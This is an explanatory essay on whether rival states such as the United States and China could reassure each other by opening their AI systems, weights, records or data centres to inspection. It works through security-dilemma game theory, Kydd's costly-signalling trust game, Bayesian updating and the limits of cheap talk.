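# Voluntary AI transparency as a costly signal of benign intent between rival states

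## What would a state prove by opening its AI systems to a rival?

Voluntary AI transparency between rival states means that one government discloses its AI systems, records or facilities to another government that fears them, although no treaty requires it. The purpose of such a disclosure, or opening, is reassurance. In the study of international relations, reassurance means trying to convince a rival that one's goals are compatible with its own, so that the rival does not arm or attack out of fear.

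Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. In September, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Governments can hold talks like these without showing each other anything, whereas opening their AI systems would let a rival examine them.

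### The security dilemma

Suppose two states each want only to be safe. The first trains a model that finds flaws in software, so that it can repair its own power grid before anyone attacks it. The same model could find flaws in the second state's grid. The second state cannot see the first one's plans, so it builds a comparable model and keeps a few attacks ready in case it needs them. The first state now faces a rival with a powerful model and attacks ready to use, so it expands its own programme, and the two states end up in a contest that neither wanted.

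Theorists call this the security dilemma. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, cite the British foreign secretary Edward Grey, who gave a similar explanation for the First World War, that each side saw the other's arms purchases before 1914 as hostile acts. AI is easy to misread in the same way. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a technology with both civilian and military uses could feed worst-case assumptions about a rival's progress and aims. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that planes and missiles can be counted, but measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may disagree widely about who is ahead.

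In the standard model of the dilemma, each state is one of two types. A benign state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative rival, while a hostile state prefers exploitation. Neither state can observe the other's type, so each assigns a probability to its rival being benign. Prior trust, written t, is that probability before the rival has done anything informative.

In the simplest form of the game, set out by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, each state either holds back or arms. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both hold back and 0 if both arm. If only one arms, it gains g and its rival loses l. For a benign state g is less than 1, so it prefers peace to arming alone. A hostile state always arms.

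If, for example, g = 0.5 and l = 1, a benign state that assumes a benign rival would hold back has an expected payoff of t − (1 − t), or 2t − 1, from holding back and 0.5t from arming. Holding back is the better choice only if t is above two thirds. At a prior trust of 60%, a benign state therefore arms even though it thinks its rival is probably benign too. The rival foresees this and arms as well, however much it trusts the first state.

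Scholars disagree about how many real conflicts fit this description. The political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded that tragic spirals between states seeking only security are probably a small share of the conflicts we observe, and that the share shrinks as information improves. His model assumes that the states interact only once. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that his conclusion need not hold when states interact repeatedly and sometimes misread each other's moves. Tragic conflict can then remain quite likely even as the chance of any single misreading approaches zero. Kydd's result is still a useful caution that a state that looks threatening may be threatening, and a theory of reassurance has to allow for that.

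### Fear of a decisive lead

In an ordinary arms race, a state that falls behind can hope to catch up. Some writers think AI may remove that hope by giving the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the leader could impose its will on rivals and keep that position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which studies how the United States might calm fears of such an advantage, uses the word "trampling" for the worst use of it, destroying another country's independence. A government that expected this might turn to preventive war, attacking now to stop a rival from becoming too strong later.

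Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, could provoke a rival to attack. Nuclear powers are safe from one another because each could retaliate after an attack. If superintelligence would let its owner disable the other side's retaliatory forces, a rival would have reason to strike the data centres and chip factories behind the project before it was finished. The rival might convince itself that a cyberattack or a conventional strike would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman take the premise of a decisive advantage from those who want the United States to race, and they examine its consequences without defending it.

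There are good reasons to doubt that premise. The political scientist James Fearon, in the Perry World House collection, thinks it unlikely that even very advanced AI could give a government high confidence in a disarming first strike against well-prepared nuclear forces. A perfect missile shield looks harder still, because an attacker could add decoys or smuggle bombs in by other routes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that very advanced AI might overwhelm a state that had only today's systems, but that if progress comes in small steps, the real competitor will be a step or so behind and no single step need be decisive. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, also expects gains to come gradually and unevenly across fields, so that neither side faces a single moment of total defeat.

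Even a mistaken fear can start a war, though. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, argues that leaders' beliefs about the pace of AI matter more for stability than the actual pace. The evidence about those beliefs is mildly comforting. Mazarr judges that neither Washington nor Beijing yet sees a moment of strategic defeat approaching, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly speeding up its own improvement. In their view, China does not appear to be racing towards superintelligence, but it may feel compelled to if it comes to believe there is a race.

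Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider a preventive attack unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. If so, the leading state might calm a frightened rival that is behind by opening its AI systems, but this would not reduce the leader's own temptation to attack.

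The follower's fear becomes a motive for war only if the follower holds three beliefs that Patell and Guest identify: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage to trample others. The follower may be unsure of each. If the United States opened its AI systems, it could influence the second belief by showing how far its programme has got, and the third by showing something about what its government wants.

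### Forms of opening

The state that opens its AI systems is the sender, and the rival that draws conclusions from this is the receiver. A signal is any action by the sender that the receiver can observe and might use to infer the sender's type. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives three conditions that must hold for reassurance to occur. The receiver must be uncertain what the sender wants. The sender's aims must not clash so badly with the receiver's that the sender would rather take what it wants immediately. And the receiver must be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the sender, since otherwise the sender would have no reason to care what the receiver thinks. Hostile and benign senders both want to avoid such measures, which include sanctions, a counter-programme or a strike, so both have a motive to look benign.

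Patell and Guest argue that the US government's assurances matter even though private companies build the country's most advanced AI systems, because the government can buy those systems and rivals may think the companies are more closely tied to the state than they are. They cite AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, which Chinese military researchers treated as evidence of American state power. To convince a rival, transparency would therefore have to cover company systems as well as the government's own.

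It could take several forms, here in rough order from the least to the most revealing:

- Published behaviour rules. Developers write documents, known as model specifications or constitutions, that set out how they intend a system to behave. Patell and Guest suggest that American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into them. The rival learns what the developer intends, and has to take on trust that training achieved it, which it sometimes does not.
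- Test results. A report might state how well a model finds software flaws or whether it will help design a weapon. The sender still picks the tests and decides which results to release.
- Model access for the rival's testers. They can put their own questions to the system and look for behaviour that the sender left out of its reports. What they learn concerns the version in front of them.
- Training records. These would show what data the developers used, what behaviour they rewarded and how much computing they spent, and so give some idea of what they were trying to build.
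- Model weights. These are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it does. A rival that holds them can run the model on its own machines, study it for as long as it likes and alter it.
- Inspectors in data centres. They can see the machines themselves, and could check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that goes on there.

The order is approximate because these steps reveal different things. Sharing a model's weights reveals almost everything about that system but little about the rest of the programme. An inspector may find a hall full of undeclared chips without examining any model.

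### What inspection shows, and what consent shows

A state that opens its AI systems to a rival gives the rival two kinds of evidence. The first is whatever testers or inspectors find. Checking claims about a system directly like this is called verification. The second is the state's willingness to let them look, which can serve as a signal whether or not they find anything of interest. Inspectors who arrive under a treaty may verify a great deal, but the rival learns little from the host's consent on the day, because refusing would have breached the treaty. When a state invites inspectors without being asked, the rival can also consider what kind of state would choose to do so.

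Verification alone may not reveal a state's intent. According to Patell and Guest, a rival that wanted to use direct inspection to rule out trampling would need to know that the advanced systems it has seen lack either the ability to help with such an attack or the disposition to do so. It would also need to know that there are no advanced systems it has not seen, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. A clean result can go out of date, because anyone who holds a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The rival would therefore have to know that nobody had changed the model after the inspection. A system with no military function might also contribute to research that leads to a weapon.

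Inspectors examine a state's AI systems, but its rival is worried about the government's intentions. The systems alone can't settle that worry, because a hostile government may own a harmless model and a benign one may own a model that could do terrible damage, just as a peaceful country may own bombers. To judge intentions, the rival has to consider how likely a hostile government and a benign one would each have been to open their systems.

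Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a rival's trust should rise when a state opens its AI systems. Suppose the rival initially sees a 30% chance that the state is benign. Of 100 such states, 30 would be benign and 70 hostile. If 80% of the benign states and 60% of the hostile ones would open up, 24 benign states and 42 hostile ones would do so. Since 24 of those 66 states are benign, the rival's trust should rise to 36%. If only 10% of the hostile states would open up, just seven would join the 24 benign ones, and trust should rise to 77%.

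If t is the receiver's prior trust that the sender is benign, and benign states open up with probability b and hostile ones with probability h, then trust after an opening is tb / (tb + (1 − t)h). The table applies this formula to a prior trust of 30% and also shows what the receiver should conclude if the sender stays closed.

| Benign states that would open up | Hostile states that would open up | Trust after an opening | Trust after a refusal |
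|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 8% | 6% | 36% | 30% |

In the last row, opening up is so costly that hardly any state of either type would do it. Yet it persuades exactly as well as opening up in the second row, because the ratio between the types is still four to three. The receiver responds to the difference between the types, so the higher cost makes openings rarer but not more informative. Yoder's general principle is that a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender, even if it costs an honest one nothing.

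In the small game above, a benign state held back only if its trust exceeded two thirds. A rise to 36% would leave it arming, while a rise to 77% would lead it to hold back. Trust of 77% is still far from certainty, but the sender may not need certainty. Patell and Guest observe that when a rival has realistic doubts about American capabilities and aims, it may be enough to raise the rival's confidence until preventive war no longer looks worthwhile.

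The inspectors' findings can be added to the calculation in the same way. Suppose they report nothing alarming in 95% of visits to benign states and in 90% of visits to hostile ones, because the hostile states have moved their dangerous work elsewhere. A clean report then raises trust only from 36% to 38%. Inspection can contribute more by deterring hostile states from inviting it. If a hostile state expects a visit to expose it, the chance that it invites one falls from 60% towards 10%.

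Rival powers have not opened their AI programmes to one another often enough for anyone to count how many of each type did so. The receiver therefore has to estimate these percentages from what each type would gain or lose by doing so, a calculation that Kydd's game of trust makes explicit. To make the estimate, the receiver also has to assume that the sender's aims will not change as its power grows.

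## When does openness separate benign states from hostile ones?

A rival can learn about a state's intentions from its openness if benign states find openness worth the risk and hostile ones do not. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when this happens using a two-round game in which states can cooperate over something small before deciding about something large. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take more risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will. Kydd returned to the game in chapter 7 of *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested it on students who played for money, with payoffs simple enough to work through by hand.

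### The two-round game

The states are benign or hostile, as in the one-round game of the previous section, and both start with the same prior trust, t. In each round they choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, which is the game theorist's word for refusing to cooperate. A state that defects against a cooperative rival exploits it. The payoffs for the second round are:

| Outcome for the state | Benign state gets | Hostile state gets |
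|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| It exploits its rival | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Its rival exploits it | 0 | 0 |

The types differ only in the top two rows. Both do equally badly when a rival exploits them, because both value their own security.

First-round payoffs are these numbers multiplied by α, the first-round stakes. At α = 0.5 the states have half as much at risk in the first round as in the second, and at α = 2 they have twice as much. After the first round, each state sees what the other did, revises its trust and chooses again in the second and final round.

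If the second round were the only one, a hostile state would always defect, since defecting earns it an extra third of a point whatever its rival does. A benign state that expected only benign rivals to cooperate would get t on average from cooperating and (1 + t)/3 from defecting, so it would cooperate only if t were at least one half. The threshold in the earlier example was two thirds because exploitation did more damage there. Two benign states with a prior trust of one third would therefore both defect.

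An earlier round can change that. Take t = 1/3 and α = 1, and suppose both states expect benign types to cooperate in the first round and hostile types to defect. Both also expect a benign state to cooperate in the second round only if both sides cooperated in the first. A benign state that cooperates at the start can expect 0.33 from the first round and 0.56 from the second, or 0.89 in total. If it defects, it can expect 0.44 and then 0.33, or 0.78 in total, because the other state won't trust it afterwards, so it does better to cooperate. A hostile state can expect 0.89 from defecting and 0.78 from pretending to be benign, so it defects. After the first round, each state knows the other's type, and two benign states can cooperate in the second without fear.

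### The four equilibria

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. The outcome just described is a separating equilibrium, in which benign and hostile types act differently, so their actions reveal their type. First-round cooperation is a costly signal in this equilibrium, an action that reveals a state's type because a hostile type would lose too much by imitating it.

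In a pooling equilibrium, both types act alike, so their actions don't show which is which. Kydd's game has two such equilibria. Cooperative pooling occurs when trust (t) is fairly high and the first-round stakes (α) are fairly low. With t = 2/3 and α = 0.2, for example, a benign state would cooperate in the second round on its prior trust alone. A hostile state gives up very little by cooperating in the first round, and doing so preserves its chance to exploit a trusting rival when more is at stake. Both types therefore cooperate in the first round, and hostile states exploit some benign ones in the second.

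Competitive pooling occurs when trust is low and the first-round stakes are high. Benign states are afraid to cooperate in the first round, so they look exactly like hostile ones, and both types defect throughout. Two benign states can end up in this situation even though each would have preferred peace.

When trust and first-round stakes are both low, the result is a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which states choose partly at random. If hostile states always faked cooperation, a cooperative move would carry no information, trust would stay below one half, and benign states would defect in the second round, so hostile states would gain nothing by faking. But if hostile states always defected, benign states would believe any cooperative move, and a hostile state would gain by faking one. Hostile states therefore fake cooperation some of the time, and benign states respond by cooperating some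 of the time. At a prior trust of one third, hostile states can fake cooperation at most half the time, because faking it more often would leave trust below one half even after a cooperative move.

The game also has a fifth equilibrium, in which everyone defects in both rounds at any level of trust and any stakes. If each state is sure that the other will defect regardless, each would be worse off cooperating alone. Yoder and Haynes follow Kydd in setting this equilibrium aside, arguing that states with enough trust would be unlikely to settle on defection when both could do better. That is reasonable for students who have never met, but two governments with decades of hostility behind them may well expect defection from each other out of habit, and then they might never try even a well-chosen first step.

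### How much to risk in the first step

The stakes at which benign and hostile states behave differently depend on how much a state gives up by cooperating in the first round compared with how much it gains from being trusted in the second.

Benign and hostile states gain equally from being trusted. With probability t, the rival is benign and will reward first-round cooperation by cooperating in the second round. A benign state then gets 1 by cooperating too, and a hostile state gets 1 by exploiting its rival. Without that trust, either would get 1/3, so the expected gain is 2t/3.

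A hostile state loses α/3 by cooperating in the first round, whatever its rival does. It gets 2α/3 instead of α if the rival cooperates, and 0 instead of α/3 if the rival defects. A benign state also loses α/3 by cooperating if its rival defects, but it gains α/3 if its rival cooperates. If the rival cooperates with probability t, a benign state's expected loss from cooperating is (1 − t)α/3 − tα/3, or α(1 − 2t)/3.

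A hostile state refuses to cooperate when its cost is at least as large as the gain, so when α/3 ≥ 2t/3, or α ≥ 2t. A benign state dares to cooperate when its cost is no larger than the gain, so when α(1 − 2t)/3 ≤ 2t/3. For t below one half, that means α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t). The types separate when both conditions hold:

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

Once t reaches one half, a benign state expects no net cost from cooperating in the first round, so the upper limit disappears.

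Yoder and Haynes tried three levels of prior trust and six values of α. Their list of predicted equilibria agrees with the formula:

| Prior trust | Stakes that separate, by the formula | Yoder and Haynes: separating | Yoder and Haynes: other equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 to 2 | 0.8 and 1 | Mixed at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6; competitive pooling at 2 |
| 1/2 | 1 or more | 1 and 2 | Cooperative pooling at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 |
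| 2/3 | 1.33 or more | 2 | Cooperative pooling at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 |

Two of these combinations lie exactly on a boundary. At t = 1/3 and α = 2, a benign state does equally well by cooperating or defecting, and Yoder and Haynes count the case as competitive pooling. At t = 1/2 and α = 1, the hostile state does equally well either way, and they count the case as separating.

### Reassurance between deeply mistrustful states

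As long as t is above zero, a benign state loses less than a hostile state, so there is always some α that only the benign state will accept. From this, Kydd's 2005 book draws the strong conclusion, quoted by Yoder and Haynes, that benign states can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with"; states with less trust only need to start smaller.

Offensive realists hold that states must compete for power because they can't know one another's intentions well enough to rely on them. They object that convincing signals rarely or never occur, because a cooperative signal is nearly always too risky or too safe. This is known as the Goldilocks problem. In their view, even benign states will not expose themselves when they are frightened, and hostile states will also cooperate when exploitation is difficult or unlikely, while they wait for a better moment.

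As a claim about what is possible between rational states, the game shows this to be wrong, because the range of suitable stakes never closes completely. Yoder and Haynes accept that much, but they note that the range shrinks as trust falls. With their payoffs, it shrinks fast:

| Prior trust | Smallest step a hostile state refuses | Largest step a benign state dares | Largest divided by smallest |
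|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 | 5 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 | 3 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

The last column falls because the types behave differently only when they meet a cooperative rival. When trust is 5%, both types are almost sure that the rival will defect, and a defecting rival hurts them equally. The benign state's expected cost is then 90% of the hostile state's, so the range between the two is narrow.

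At a trust of 10%, a government that aims for the middle of the range and misjudges the stakes by 15% will fall outside it. A benign state will refuse to take part if the stakes are too high, and hostile states will have a reason to join in if they are too low. The government also needs a good estimate of trust. At a trust of 15%, the range runs from 0.30 to 0.43, so a step designed for a trust of 10% would be too small. Yoder and Haynes assume equal trust on both sides for convenience, and they report that Kydd's main results hold without that assumption. With these payoffs, though, two states whose trust differs may need first steps of different sizes, with the less trusting state risking less.

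Realists are therefore wrong that a suitable first step cannot exist, but they have a point that one is hard to find. A state that is uncertain of its rival's intentions need not act as if it were certain of hostility, although some realists argue that it must. John Mearsheimer, whose work Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss, assumes that states can never be certain of one another's intentions, yet a benign state in Kydd's game cooperates in the final round with trust of only one half. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states, since a rational state would not ignore an informative signal. They think it may still describe how some people behave, because their students cooperated less often than the game predicts.

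A state can avoid part of the difficulty by choosing a first step that its rival cannot exploit. Most forms of opening in the previous section fail this test, since they give the rival something it could use. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic policies are often more useful than measures such as arms reductions for building trust between rivals, because they can reveal a state's intentions without exposing it to exploitation. In Kydd's game a benign state refuses a large first step only because it fears being exploited, so the upper limit would not apply without that fear. A government might give its own courts the power to inspect its military AI projects, and let its rival watch how they use it. Such a law would inform the rival only if hostile governments disliked it more than benign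 ones did.

### An exchange of AI disclosures

Two states could adapt Kydd's game into a plan for showing each other their AI systems. Suppose they agree informally that on a certain day each will let the other's testers examine a model that finds flaws in software. A year later, if all has gone well, each will show its training records and admit inspectors to its data centres. No treaty binds them, so either can pull out.

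In the first round, a state cooperates if it gives the visiting testers the access it promised, and defects if it turns them away at the last minute while its own testers are already at work in the rival's laboratory. A benign state would most prefer that both sides disclose, because both could then stop preparing for the worst. A hostile state would rather study its rival's model while keeping its own hidden. Either type of state does worst if it alone discloses.

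α depends on how much harm each side could do with what it sees on the first day, compared with the harm it could do with the records and inspections. Limited access to an older model might put α at 0.1, while a copy of the best model's weights might put it well above 1. If prior trust is one third, the first exchange should put at least two thirds as much at risk as the second. If prior trust is 10%, the share should be about a fifth to a quarter. Two states that began by swapping test results they had already published would go through with it whatever their intentions, so neither would learn much. If they began with the weights of their best models, even benign states would probably refuse.

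After the first day, each government looks at what its rival did. If only benign states give the promised access, as in the separating equilibrium, a state that gave it must be benign, and the inspections can go ahead. If one side turned the testers away, the other cancels the second exchange, having lost at most what it showed on the first day.

In practice no one knows α precisely, since each government would have to guess what its rival could do with several weeks of access. When trust is one third, the largest suitable step is three times the smallest, so a rough guess might be good enough, but at 10% the same guess would probably be too rough.

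The exchange also differs from the game in what each side learns. In the payoffs above, a hostile state gives up a third of a point, multiplied by α, when it joins in mutual disclosure instead of exploiting its rival. A hostile state that is behind in AI may give up less, because it learns from its rival's model during the exchange. If it learns enough to value the first exchange as much as exploiting its rival, then at a prior trust of one third, the smallest step it would refuse rises from 0.67 to 1, while the largest step a benign state would risk remains 2. Yoder similarly argues that cooperation on arms control or trade is a credible signal only if the terms favour the receiver, because a hostile sender would otherwise accept them for its own advantage. A state that wants to prove its good intentions in an AI exchange may therefore have to reveal more than it sees, which adds to its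 risk.

Kydd's players also see each other's first move perfectly. Testers might not know whether they had the promised model or a weaker one, and they might mistake a technical failure for obstruction. If each side has a one in ten chance of misreading a genuine disclosure, two benign states will both read each other correctly only 81% of the time. In the other cases, at least one defects because it wrongly concludes that its rival is hostile.

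In the repeated game that Acemoglu and Wolitzky study, two states eventually return to cooperation after a misreading if it is public. If it is private, a state does not know that its rival has misread its move, so it cannot tell retaliation from hostility, and the two may end up in permanent conflict. This is a good reason for the two teams of testers to write a joint report. Each government would then know what the other had concluded and could explain itself before the next exchange.

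### Building trust in larger and larger steps

In Kydd's separating equilibrium, a single well-chosen step shows whether a state is benign or hostile. Real first steps will usually leave some doubt, because hostile states differ in how much they have to hide, and some of them will take the same step. Trust would then have to grow over several rounds.

Suppose 90% of benign states and 30% of hostile ones would take a certain step. By Bayes' rule, a receiver whose trust in its rival starts at 10% should raise it to 25% when the rival takes the step. If the rival then takes a second step that divides the remaining states in the same proportions, trust rises to 50%, and a third such step raises it to 75%. At that level of trust, a benign state in the game above would cooperate even at full stakes.

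The receiver learns little more when a state repeats the same step. A hostile state that accepted a visit from foreign testers in the spring can probably accept another in the autumn, because it has already found that it can tolerate one. Each new step has to be one that some of the remaining hostile states would refuse.

The formula for α also gives larger steps as trust grows. At a trust of 10%, α ranges from 0.20 to 0.25, and at 25% it ranges from 0.50 to 1. Benign states can risk more because they are more confident that the other side will reciprocate. They also need to risk more, because a hostile state that is more likely to have a benign rival gains more from pretending to be benign, and a step that would have deterred it at lower trust no longer does.

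For AI, a sequence might begin with visits to test one older model, move on to the newest models, then to the records of how developers trained them, and end with inspections of data centres. If either side refused a step, both could stop there. But they could not take back what they had already shown, so the early steps should reveal things that will soon be out of date.

### When only one state opens up

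A state may also open its AI systems without waiting for its rival to do the same. The receiver only watches at first, then decides whether to treat the sender as benign. The test is simpler in this case. A benign sender must gain more from being trusted than it loses by opening up, and a hostile sender must gain less than it loses.

Suppose a trusting rival would lift its sanctions and slow its military AI programme, and that this would be worth 10 to either type of sender. If the harm from opening up were 6 for a benign sender and 13 for a hostile one, only the benign sender would open up, and the receiver could believe the signal.

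The same arithmetic shows how openness can fail to separate the two types. If a hostile sender could easily hide its worst projects and would lose only 8 by opening up, it would open up too. If the secrets at risk were so valuable that even a benign sender would lose 11, neither type would open up. Yoder makes the general point that a signal loses its credibility if it benefits honest and dishonest senders alike, and that neither type is likely to send one that leaves both worse off. Kydd's payoffs make trust equally valuable to both types, but a hostile state might gain more from being trusted because it plans to exploit its unprepared rival. If trust were worth 15 to it, a loss of 13 would not deter it from opening up.

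Kydd's range of α comes from applying the same test to an exchange, where the gain is 2t/3 and the loss is α(1 − 2t)/3 for a benign state and α/3 for a hostile one. The exchange itself helps to separate the types, because a benign state may meet a cooperative rival and values mutual cooperation more than a hostile state does, so it loses less by cooperating. A state that opens up alone, however, knows that its rival will not reciprocate in the first round. With Kydd's payoffs, both types would then lose exactly α/3, and since they also gain equally from being trusted, no value of α would separate them.

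A one-sided opening that only exposes the sender's secrets may therefore prove very little, however valuable the secrets are. To be convincing, it has to harm a hostile sender more than a benign one, for instance by revealing plans a hostile sender needs to hide or by making them harder to carry out. A government that publishes the design of its best chatbot loses something it would have liked to keep, whether it is benign or hostile. Admitting inspectors to the data centres where a hostile government would train its cyberweapons would set back a hostile government far more than a benign one.

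### The cost of reliable rewards

The sender's gain depends partly on what the receiver gives in return. Rewarding every cooperative move gives the sender a reason to make more of them. But in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, Haynes and Yoder (2024) find that reliably returning cooperation also gives hostile senders a strong reason to cooperate. A sender's cooperation is then weaker evidence of its intentions.

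In the example above, where a benign sender loses 6 by opening up and a hostile one loses 13, any reward between those figures separates them. If the receiver offers 10, only benign senders open up. If it doubles the offer to 20, both types do, so the receiver learns nothing about the sender's intentions. If its trust was 30% before, it is still 30%.

The receiver may still benefit from an insincere sender's openness, because the sender could find it harder to prepare an attack while inspectors are in its data centres. The receiver would lose this benefit if it cut the reward to 10, because a hostile sender would then stay closed. According to Haynes and Yoder, strict reciprocity secures cooperation from hostile states in the short run, while a less reciprocal policy makes cooperation a better guide to who can be trusted in the long run. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*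 illustrates this trade-off with British foreign policy before the First World War and draws lessons for relations between the United States and China.

Whether a large or small reward is better depends on the receiver's most urgent worry. A government that fears an attack within months might offer a large reward to get its inspectors in, and leave the question of motives for later. One that has to decide whether to live beside a much stronger rival for decades needs to know what that rival wants, and should offer less at first. Smaller rewards are hard to stick to, though. If only benign senders open up, a benign receiver that sees its rival do so will want to cooperate fully, and a hostile sender that foresees this will expect a larger reward than the receiver announced.

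A receiver that can't hold back its reward could ask for more openness instead. Suppose it offers 20 but also asks for access to training records, which would make a benign sender lose another 5 and a hostile one another 10. Their total losses would then be 11 and 23, so again only a benign sender would accept.

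## Why do cheap gestures fail to persuade?

A hostile government can promise peace as easily as a benign one. Such promises are cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice from either type of government. Because both types would make the same promise, hearing it should not change how much a rival trusts the government that made it.

Even a sincere promise can reveal little about a state's intentions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both probably meant it. A leader who hopes to dominate a rival has as much reason as a peaceful one to keep software away from the launch decision, because a false alarm could destroy both countries. The pledge may make an accidental war less likely, but neither government learned much from it about what the other wants.

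The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, has a similar weakness. It is not legally binding, and much of it matched rules that the Pentagon already applied to its own weapons. A pledge would reveal more about intent if keeping it made aggression harder. For example, a government might promise not to train systems that locate its rival's missile submarines. A hostile government would dislike keeping that promise, but it could still make the promise and train the systems in secret unless someone could detect the violation.

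### Why two peaceful states may fail to talk their way out of an arms race

Talk can fail even when neither state is hostile. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) studies two states that want only security but are unsure how much of an advantage the attacker has. With AI, they might be unsure whether the newest models are better at breaking into computer networks or at defending them. If attack has the advantage, each state does best to arm, whatever its rival does. If defence has the advantage, each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

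Each government makes its own estimate of whether attack or defence has the advantage, which may be slightly wrong, and doesn't see its rival's. A government whose estimate clearly favours attack will arm. If a government's estimate is a little more favourable to defence, its rival's is as likely to be lower as higher, so there may be a 50% chance that the rival will arm. In the one-round game described earlier, a benign state held back only if it was at least two thirds sure that its rival would hold back too, so this government also arms. A government whose estimate is slightly more favourable to defence then has the same worry about rivals with estimates just below its own, and it arms as well. The same argument applies to every higher estimate, so both states arm even when defence has a large advantage.

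In one version of the model, one state knows the true balance between offence and defence, and the other's estimate may be off by as much as ξ. If a state holds back only when it is at least p sure that its rival will too, each step of the argument raises the estimate needed for cooperation by ξ(2p − 1). With p at two thirds and ξ at one point, each step adds a third of a point. A government whose estimate is 10 points in favour of defence is certain that defence has the advantage, and certain that its rival knows this too. Yet after a little over thirty steps, the estimate needed for cooperation is higher than its own, so it does not hold back. If p were below one half, the required estimate would not rise, and the two states could cooperate.

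Talking does not help these states, because each wants its rival to hold back regardless of its own plans. A government that is about to arm will therefore send the message most likely to make its rival hold back, so a government that sincerely intends to hold back cannot distinguish itself by what it says.

Acharya and Ramsay proved, for several kinds of conversation, that talk does not stop rival states from arming. When only one state can speak, both still arm if it chooses from a finite list of messages, however long. When both can speak and each chooses between two messages, the proof covers only quite fearful states, which would have to be more than seven-eighths sure that their rival would hold back before doing so themselves. Talk does help in some other models. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström found that it can make cooperation more likely when each state is unsure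 how costly arming would be for the other.

This problem differs from the one in Kydd's game, where states are uncertain about each other's aims. Acharya and Ramsay consider their assumptions consistent with the situation that led to the First World War, but not with the one that led to the Second, when Germany actually wanted to overturn the existing order. They also suspect that costly signals would often work where talk fails.

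Openness could also help such states if both governments watched the same test of an AI model and each saw the other watching, because neither would then have to guess what the other had measured. The United States and China have discussed something that could lead to this. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech of 10 November in which the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A hostile government could join such an exchange, so joining would reveal little about a government's aims. Better testing methods alone would not solve the problem either, because in the model both states arm however small their errors are. The two governments would have to see the same results and know that they had both seen them.

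### When talk has consequences

Despite these results, diplomats do learn from conversation. Trager (2016) reports in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* that about half of the inferences in the documents of British foreign policy elites between the Crimean War and the First World War came from diplomatic encounters. Words that are free to say may still have consequences. Game theorists call a message costly if sending it costs $100, but costless if sending it is free and another actor reacts by taking $100 from the sender, even though the sender loses the same amount in both cases.

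Threats are often informative because making them is risky. A threatened state may look for allies, build arms or strike first, so a government that makes a threat anyway shows that it cares a great deal about the dispute. Trager (2010) modeled such crises in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* and found in simulations that this kind of communication made conflict less likely.

Promises of peace are harder to make informative than threats. A hostile sender wants its rival to believe the promise and lower its guard, whereas a rival that believes a threat may prepare to resist. A false promise hurts the sender only if somebody punishes it later.

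Voters could in principle make a leader's statements credible by punishing leaders who don't follow through. Leaders who publicly threaten another country and then back down look weak and may lose office for it. That risk gives bluffers a reason to hesitate, but not leaders who intend to carry out their threats. Yoder argues that voters seldom make promises to a rival credible in this way, because a hawkish public is unlikely to punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to an adversary. In experiments that Yoder cites, audiences punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Allies might punish a broken promise, but only if they disapproved of the change and could leave the alliance without serious harm to themselves. If the United States promised to show its best AI models to China and then broke that promise, few of its allies would be likely to complain.

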